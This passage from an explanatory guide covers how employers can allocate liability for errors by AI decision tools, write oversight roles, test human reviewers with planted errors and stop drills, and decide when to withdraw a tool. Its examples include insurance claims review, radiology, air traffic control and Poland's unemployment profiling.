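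Radiologists seem to be in a worse position. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025) had 1,334 adults read about a radiologist who missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. Among the roughly 650 who read about the bleed, about 56% sided with the patient when there was no AI, and 50% did when the AI had also missed the bleed, a difference that could be due to chance. When the AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, about 73% sided with the patient. Telling participants that half of the tool's flags were false alarms lowered that figure to around 50%.

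The participants read short stories online, without lawyers, expert witnesses or other jurors, so the percentages are weak evidence about real verdicts. But even if the percentages are wrong, a radiologist who expects trouble for every rejected flag will accept more flags, including false ones, and send more healthy patients for further tests. The doctors in the heart-sound experiment replaced correct answers with the failing tool's wrong ones even though they faced no lawsuit. A hospital can reduce the pressure by recording the tool's false-alarm rate, so that a jury hears it, and by promising in writing to defend staff who give a clinical reason for disagreeing.

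### Allocating the loss in advance

An employer can apply all this before an accident by listing foreseeable failures. For each one, it should write down who would have the information, time and permission to prevent it. It should then find out who would currently bear the loss, which means reading the insurance policies, the supplier's contract and the staff appraisal rules as well as the law. If the two differ, liability does not match control, and the employer should correct the mismatch.

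For an insurer that uses a tool like nH Predict, part of the list might look like this:

| Foreseeable failure | Who could prevent it | Who bears the loss now | How to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A software update makes predictions too short | The maker, and the manager who approved the update | The patient, unless an appeal succeeds | The insurer pays for the care and recovers the cost from the maker under their contract |
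| Reviewers have two minutes for each file | The manager who set the quota | The patient, and the reviewer who signed | The insurer pays and indemnifies the reviewer; the error counts in the manager's appraisal |
| A reviewer with enough time doesn't open the file | The reviewer | The patient | The insurer pays; the reviewer answers for it at work |
| A reviewer grants a reasonable extension that proves unnecessary | Nobody, reliably | The insurer, and the reviewer through a missed target | The insurer absorbs the cost and removes it from the target |

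In the first three rows, the patient receives compensation no matter who was at fault. The employer can argue with the maker or discipline the reviewer later, so an 85-year-old patient doesn't have to wait for the outcome.

An indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone's losses, should pay for a lawyer from the first interview, because an employee may say something damaging long before anyone files a claim. It should continue after the employee leaves; Uber laid Vasquez off in 2018, five years before her case ended. It should cover honest mistakes, including a needless stop, but not deliberate misconduct such as watching television at the wheel. A maker's indemnity is worth only as much as the maker can pay, so a company that relies on a small maker should ask to see its insurance.

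Some losses can't be transferred to an insurer or employer. No insurer can take over a criminal conviction, and the rules of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority forbid a firm from paying a fine the regulator imposes on an employee. If the list shows that a supervisor could be prosecuted for a failure they can't reliably prevent, the employer has to change the job itself by adding a second person, slowing the system down or taking the human out of that task.

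The employer should update the list whenever it changes the role. When Uber removed the second operator, it saved a salary and gave the remaining operator a larger share of the risk. An entry for "operator stops watching the road" would have listed Vasquez in one column and, in the next, the managers who decided she would work alone.

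## Writing the role down and testing whether it works

An employer that has listed who could prevent each failure already has much of the supervisor's job description. The description should state what the supervisor may do and what the employer will provide, in enough detail for an outsider to check both. Without one, the supervisor has to guess what the job is. Most participants in the grading workshops in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* guessed wrong at first and repeated the AI's work instead of overseeing it.

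Writing a role down can also reveal that a safeguard has no power. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EDPS, the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, gives the example of Ofqual, the British exams regulator. In 2020, Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise exam grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group that couldn't change how it applied the algorithm. Anyone who had tried to list the group's powers would have noticed this before the results came out.

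Even a supervisor with real powers on paper may prevent little harm in practice, and finding out takes a test.

### A template, filled in for air traffic control

Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting oversight. The user first describes the task, the AI system, the people who work with it and the organisation around them. For each layer of oversight, the user then records who the overseers are, what they know, what they may decide and what they must do. The last part covers how the overseers monitor the system, assess risks, make decisions and intervene.

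One of their worked examples is air traffic control, where AI tools predict traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, warn of collisions and recommend routes that avoid them. Controllers can't pause the work to think, because aircraft in flight can't park. The entries for the overseers, shortened, look like this:

| Field | Real-time oversight | Systemic oversight | Compliance oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
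| Composition | Controllers and their supervisors | Experienced controllers, safety engineers, AI developers | Compliance officers, safety staff, audit teams |
| Competence | Traffic patterns, aircraft performance, local airspace, weather | Experience of air traffic control plus technical training | Aviation standards and regulation |
| Authority | Override or ignore a recommendation at once; disable a faulty system; move work to others; call technical staff | No entry | Demand evidence; order corrections; approve or suspend systems and people |
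| Responsibility | Prevent incidents within and between sectors of airspace | Test the AI, find the causes of faults, retrain models | Find breaches of the rules and coordinate the corrections |

The missing entry may be an oversight by whoever filled in the form. Gaube and colleagues deliberately left differences between their examples unedited, and they tell users to skip whatever isn't relevant. Their example of an automated insulin pump does include this entry, which lists clinicians adjusting the treatment settings and manufacturers releasing software updates. An employer should still worry about a gap like this in its own form, because its engineers could find out why a tool keeps making the same mistake and still need to persuade someone else to let them fix it.

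The form also contains a small contradiction. Under "authority", both controllers and their supervisors may disable a malfunctioning system, but under "decide", supervisors make the decisions about switching systems on and off. The form lists unclear responsibilities between controllers and supervisors as a risk, so somebody should settle this before a system fails. Comparing the two entries takes a minute, and finding contradictions like this is probably the best reason to fill in the template.

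Many air traffic organisations keep a basic backup system for when the main system is stopped, with just enough functions for every aircraft to land safely. Most also test changes in simulation before using them, often for several weeks without an incident.

The template has no standard field for the number of cases per day, how the employer pays the overseer, or who bears the loss after a mistake. Users may add fields, and these three are worth adding because workload, pay and liability can each undo the authority recorded elsewhere on the form.

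### Official guidance and unfinished standards

Spain's AI supervisory agency has published more practical advice than the AI Act itself contains. AESIA (2025) issued the guide as an introduction to Article 14. It isn't legally binding, and the agency planned to revise it once lawmakers had approved the Digital Omnibus. It recommends that:

- the system record both the action it proposed and the action the person finally took;
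- somebody be able to deactivate the system immediately, with a plan for continuing the work without it;
- training end with an evaluation of what people have learned;
- the provider build in a "forced error" mode, which produces deliberate mistakes to test whether people notice them.

The agency also lists 32 documents that a provider or deployer can prepare. None is a job description for an individual supervisor, although the governance documents could include one.

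For high-risk systems, AESIA usually recommends that a person validate every action, even when the volume is high. Without enough staff, this leads to the kind of rapid signing that former Cigna employees described. A deployer that follows the recommendation should first work out how many reviewers it needs.

A finished European standard would carry more weight than a guide, because a company that follows a harmonised standard can generally presume that it meets the part of the AI Act the standard covers. The relevant draft, prEN 18229-1 on logging, transparency and human oversight, was still in development when AESIA revised its guide on 10 December 2025. ISO/IEC 42105, an international project on guidance for human oversight, is not among the standards the agency lists and would not create that presumption by itself. An employer should check the current stage of both before citing either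 in a contract, since the wording of a draft can change.

### A role description for a claims reviewer

For an insurer that uses a tool like nH Predict, a one-page description of the reviewer's job could read as follows.

| Line | Wording | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | The reviewer decides whether payment continues after the predicted date, and reviews no other claims | A narrow scope makes it possible to measure how long a file takes and which errors matter |
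| Power over one case | The reviewer can set a new date, which takes effect without a countersignature, or send the file to a specialist while payment continues | A doubtful reviewer needs an alternative to signing |
| Power to stop | After seeing the same fault three times in a week, the reviewer can switch the tool off for that type of patient; only the head of clinical review can restart it, in writing | A partial stop costs little if the reviewer is wrong |
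| Cases per day | No more than 30 | At 12 minutes each, they take 360 of about 400 usable minutes |
| Information shown | The medical notes, the prediction, the number of similar patients behind it and the tool's known weak spots; each month, the outcomes of a random sample of past cases | The notes are independent of the tool, and the sample includes patients who never appealed |
| Training | A yearly test with 30 known errors among correct predictions; one file in ten decided before the tool shows its date | The reviewer has to recognise errors and keep the skill of deciding unaided |
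| Reporting faults | A named engineer replies within two working days | Correcting one file doesn't repair the tool |
| Pay | Pay, ratings and bonuses don't depend on agreement with the tool, files closed or length of stay | A target for any of these can make a correct override expensive |
| Protection | Nobody may penalise a reasoned override or stop that proves wrong; the audit committee hears complaints | The AI Act gives no such protection, so the contract has to |
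| Liability | The insurer pays for wrong decisions and for the reviewer's lawyer; the reviewer answers at work for files they didn't open | The reviewer controls whether they read a file, but not how good the tool is |

Managers will probably object most to the daily limit and the pay rule. An insurer with 300 files a day would need ten reviewers, and a reviewer whose pay doesn't depend on output could work slowly. A manager can deal with slow work by talking to the reviewer and reading some of the files. If the insurer can't afford ten reviewers, it should send fewer decisions through the tool or change the process. If it raised the limit to 100 instead, most of the rest of the page would no longer be true.

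The threshold of three faults in a week is a guess. An insurer should adjust it after seeing how often reviewers use the power and how often they turn out to be right.

### Why the override rate misleads

Once the role exists, the reviewer's override rate is the easiest thing to measure. Suppose the system makes 200 errors in 10,000 cases. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors corrects 160 of them. If the same reviewer wrongly changes 1% of the 9,800 correct outputs, that adds 98 overrides. The total is 258, an override rate of 2.58%.

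Someone who overrides 258 cases at random has exactly the same rate.

| Result in 10,000 cases | Good reviewer | Random overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 160 | About 5 |
| Correct outputs changed | 98 | About 253 |
| Total overrides | 258 | 258 |
| Wrong decisions remaining | 138 | About 448 |

With no reviewer at all, there would be 200 wrong decisions. The good reviewer reduces them by almost a third, and the random one more than doubles them. (This assumes that every corrected error becomes a right decision and every changed correct output becomes a wrong one.)

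In general, if the system is wrong in a share e of cases, and the reviewer catches a share c of the errors and wrongly changes a share f of the correct outputs, the override rate is

r = ec + (1 − e)f.

The employer knows what share of the system's outputs the reviewer changes. It usually doesn't know what share of outputs are wrong, what share of those errors the reviewer catches, or what share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly changes. Even if it knew that 2% of outputs were wrong, a change rate of 2.58% would fit a reviewer who catches every error and wrongly changes 0.59% of the correct outputs. It would also fit one who catches no errors and wrongly changes 2.63% of the correct outputs.

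Because correct outputs far outnumber errors, small changes in f matter a lot. The reviewer who catches 160 errors does as much harm as good once f reaches 160 / 9,800, or about 1.6%. If a wrongly ended stay is much worse than an unnecessary extra week, the insurer can accept more unnecessary extensions than this, but it should decide how many.

The override rate is still useful as an upper limit on how many errors were corrected, and a sudden change in it is a reason to read some files.

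### Poland's unemployment profiles

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system that put each unemployed person into one of three groups, called profiles, which determined what help the person could apply for. The software used 24 pieces of information, some from registration and others from an interview in which a clerk had to match each answer to an option on a fixed list. The clerk could then accept or change the profile. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics indicate that clerks changed just under 1 in 100 profiles.

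The rate at which clerks changed the software's profiles doesn't by itself prove that they did a bad job. If the software put 5% of people in the wrong profile, the clerks corrected at most a fifth of its errors. If it was wrong about only 0.5% of people, they could have corrected every error.

Other evidence suggests that staff couldn't check the algorithm's results properly. AlgorithmWatch reports that they mostly lacked the time to consider the results in detail, and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. Clerks also had to justify changing a result but not accepting it. OeAW's *Human in the loop*, which announces a seminar by the researcher Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska, refers to evidence from her study of the scheme that frontline staff relied too heavily on the algorithm's advice. EDPS recommends that deployers presume a system is making the decisions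 itself when people depend this much on its recommendations.

The low rate may also understate the clerks' influence. Some clerks changed the answers they entered to get the profile they wanted. When the software then recommended that profile and the clerk accepted it, the case appeared in the statistics as agreement. The record AESIA proposes, of the recommendation and the final decision, would not have shown this either, so an auditor would also need a record of every change to the inputs.

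More basically, nobody had defined a correct profile. The labour ministry had adjusted the formula to put roughly 20% of people in the first profile, 60% in the second and 20% in the third, without basing these shares on any measurement of people's needs. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, gives the actual shares as 2%, 65% and 33%. Without a standard for a correct profile, an auditor could count the clerks' changes but couldn't say which were improvements, so an employer has to write that standard before it can test anyone.

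### Planting known errors

A seeded-error test measures what the override rate can't. The employer places known errors among ordinary files and counts how many the reviewer corrects.

#### Choosing and placing the errors

The best errors to plant are ones the tool has made. The insurer can find them in successful appeals, complaints and second readings of old files, then reproduce them in similar cases. If a patient's notes point to a 30-day stay, a plausible prediction of 16 days tests whether anyone has read the notes, while an obviously wrong prediction of 400 days would test very little.

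The employer should also plant errors where reviewers don't expect them. Participants in the grading workshops thought the AI would do worst on extreme cases, such as exams with no points or full points. Reviewers who check mainly those cases will do well on a test with errors only there, but will miss errors in the middle of the range. The test should include errors in both places and spread them over the whole shift, so that some come in the last hour, when reviewers are tired.

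If every third file contains a planted error, reviewers will soon realise they are being tested. One planted error in 20 files is a reasonable compromise. A reviewer who checks 30 files a day would encounter 50 planted errors in about 33 working days, and a team of five would encounter a total of 50 in seven.

#### Keeping the errors away from patients

If the employer puts a false prediction in a live file and the reviewer misses it, a patient could lose coverage. AESIA therefore wants the forced error mode to work only in test environments. But reviewers who know they are in a test environment will probably look harder than usual.

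An insurer can get most of the benefits of a live test by using closed cases. It copies the file of a patient whose claim ended long ago, changes the name and dates, and puts the copy in the reviewer's ordinary queue. The copy has no connection to the systems that send letters and payments, so the reviewer's decision can't affect a patient. The phone number in the file should reach the people running the test, because a conscientious reviewer may call the nursing home. At the end of each day, someone should check that every planted file is out of the queue.

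The planted files should count towards the limit of 30, or they will take time away from real patients. Reviewers should know that the tests exist, but not which files are planted. The insurer also has to check that data protection law lets it use old medical records in this way.

#### Reading the result

Suppose a reviewer corrects 40 of 50 planted errors. Their estimated catch rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. If the insurer requires at least 75%, this result doesn't establish whether the reviewer meets the standard. It also doesn't show that the reviewer is better than a colleague who caught 35, since a difference of five could easily be due to chance. Narrowing the interval to about five points either way would take roughly 250 planted errors, so judging a whole team is usually more practical than judging one person.

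The rate at which a reviewer wrongly changes correct outputs is even harder to estimate, because it is normally low. If the reviewer wrongly changes 5 of 500 correct outputs, the estimate is 1%, with an interval of about 0.4% to 2.3%, which includes the break-even point of 1.6%. After 550 test files, the insurer would know that this reviewer catches most errors but still couldn't be sure that the reviews do more good than harm.

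To score this part of the test, the insurer needs files whose predictions are known to be right. It can ask two experienced clinicians to set a date independently, without seeing the tool's date, and use only the files on which they agree. This makes the test somewhat easier than real work, because it excludes files on which experts disagree.

### Harsh errors and lenient errors

Counting every override as a caught error would give too much credit to a reviewer who notices an error but corrects only part of it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), an experiment published in PNAS Nexus, measured how fully people corrected errors.

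Researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The teachers also received a list showing which of the five answers were correct, so they could easily work out the fair mark. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers, making the suggestion too harsh, and 2 for others, making it too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the suggestion came from either a colleague or an AI system. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

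When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.4 points away from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had made it, and 1.6 points away if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences such as the teachers' age, education and county, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased this distance, which they call the "grading fairness gap", by 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22%. The raw averages differ by about 14%, so the size of the effect depends somewhat on the adjustments.

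When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference. The interval was wide, from 0.63 points closer to the fair mark to 0.41 points further away, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect.

The extra unfairness came from teachers leaving low marks too low, rather than from teachers interfering too much. An employer that audits only cases where someone overrode the AI would therefore miss most of it. The auditor should also read cases that the reviewer accepted and measure how far each correction went. A reviewer who raises a 5 to a 6 when the correct mark is 8 has overridden the system but left two thirds of the error in place.

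For an insurer, the equivalent of a harsh mark is a predicted stay that is too short. If claims reviewers behave like these teachers, they will defer to the tool most on the errors that hurt patients. Reviewers may behave differently, because the teachers were marking an exercise in an online survey and no student depended on the result. But the possibility is a good reason to plant errors in both directions and report the two catch rates separately. A combined rate of 80% could come from catching 95% of the stays that are too long and 65% of those that are too short.

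The effect was clear among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, but not among the others. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these group differences because they are uncertain. Still, an employer shouldn't assume that the person who most likes the tool will be the best at supervising it.

The reason the label mattered is less clear. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to teachers seeing a harsh AI as competent. But the teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both the harsh and the lenient cases, and they gave these ratings after choosing their marks. The explanation may be right, but an employer shouldn't base a training course on it yet.

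### Drills, review times and refused overrides

#### Stopping the system

A stop control needs its own test. In a drill, someone gives the reviewer evidence of a serious fault and measures how long it takes before new predictions stop reaching files. The person running the drill should record when the reviewer noticed the evidence, decided to stop and pressed the control, since delays in deciding and delays in the software need different remedies. At least one drill a year should take place at an hour when the usual manager is asleep.

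The drill should continue after the tool has stopped. If a file takes 18 minutes without the tool instead of 12, a reviewer can finish 20 a day instead of 30, so two days without the tool leave each reviewer 20 files behind. The insurer needs to know in advance whether payments will continue for the patients whose files are waiting. It should also have someone who isn't authorized to restart the tool try to do so, to check that they can't.

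A perfect record over a few drills is weak evidence, as it is in a short test of a trainee. A control that works 78% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing twelve drills in a row. Engineers can test the software hundreds of times outside working hours and save the drills with staff to find out how people respond.

#### Measuring how long reviews take

The system's logs can show how long each file was open and which documents the reviewer opened. The insurer should look at the shortest reviews and at files whose medical notes nobody opened. The average time isn't very informative, since a reviewer could spend an hour on each of five difficult files and 30 seconds on each of the rest.

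A long review time doesn't prove that the reviewer was careful, because the reviewer may have left the file open over lunch. If managers punish short times, more reviewers will leave files open without working on them. The logged times are more useful when compared with the results of the planted errors. If reviewers catch 85% of errors in files they spend at least ten minutes on and 40% in files they spend three minutes on, the insurer has a good reason to look at the workload, although the difficulty of the files could explain part of the difference.

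#### Asking about overrides that failed

Some overrides never appear in the statistics because a manager reversed them or the reviewer decided not to attempt them. The log can help identify reversals if it records the tool's recommendation, the reviewer's decision and the decision still in force a week later. AESIA recommends recording the system's action and the person's final action, which may not show that a manager changed the reviewer's decision.

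Interviews are the only practical way to find out about overrides that nobody attempted. Someone outside the reviewer's chain of command should ask about the last file the reviewer signed despite having doubts, and what would have happened if they hadn't signed it. The interviewer can also show the reviewer a planted error they let through, and ask whether they failed to notice it or noticed it but held back, for example because they had already made four changes that day.

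Reviewers will give honest answers only if the answers can't hurt them. The interviewer should combine the reviewers' answers when reporting them, and should not give names to the managers who set the reviewers' pay.

### What a failed test should change

Retraining the reviewer after a bad result helps only if the reviewer lacked knowledge or practice. Employers will be tempted to do it every time because it is the cheapest response.

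| Result | Likely problem | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers miss errors in notes they never opened | Too little time, or a screen that hides the notes | Fewer files a day, or a different screen |
| They read the notes and still miss the error | They don't know this kind of fault | Training with real examples of it |
| They correct errors only part of the way | The prediction influences their judgment | Leave the prediction out of that type of file |
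| They change many correct outputs | No shared standard | A written definition of a correct decision |
| They notice errors but sign anyway | Pay, managers or fear of blame | The pay rule, the protection or the manager |
| Their overrides don't last | Someone else holds the real authority | Limit who can reverse a decision, and require reasons |
| The stop takes too long | Permission, distance or faulty software | Give the control to someone on shift, or repair it |
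| Nobody catches a particular error | The file doesn't contain the evidence | An automatic check, or no use of the tool for those patients |

The employer should test again after each change, with new errors, because reviewers will remember the old ones.

#### When to withdraw the system

The tool and its reviewer together should make fewer wrong decisions than the employer would get without the tool. If experienced reviewers working without the tool would make 300 wrong decisions in 10,000 cases, the tool and its reviewer should make fewer than 300 in the same cases.

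| Tool's error rate | Errors caught | Correct outputs wrongly changed | Wrong decisions in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 1% | 138 |
| 5% | 80% | 1% | 195 |
| 5% | 50% | 1% | 345 |
| 2% | 80% | 3% | 334 |

In the third case, the employer should withdraw the tool unless it can quickly repair the tool or improve the reviewing. In the fourth, the tool alone would make only 200 errors, but the reviewers raise the total to 334. Withdrawing the tool would reduce the total to 300, though fixing the review could reduce it further. These totals count every error equally, so an insurer should also calculate them with more weight on the errors that hurt patients most.

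It should also calculate them separately for different groups of people, because a tool with a good average can still be much worse than a human reviewer for one group. In Poland, the national audit office found that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in the third profile, which in practice offered little help.

Often the employer can stop using the tool for part of the work and keep it for the rest. In a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, a committee limits an AI tool to certain groups of patients, and a senior clinician suspends it for the conditions it has been getting wrong and reports the problem to the maker. An insurer could likewise keep using predictions for routine knee surgery but stop using them for patients with complicated fractures.

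Some failures justify withdrawing the whole system immediately, regardless of the overall results. One is that the stop control doesn't work and there is no other way to halt the system. Another is that most reviewers miss a type of error that could kill someone, and the employer can't exclude the cases where it occurs.

The employer should write these limits down before the first test and name the person who will apply them, preferably someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the tool. Poland had no such limits. AlgorithmWatch reports that in an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% said the system should change. The government decided to abolish the system only after the Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have specified which personal data the tool could use.
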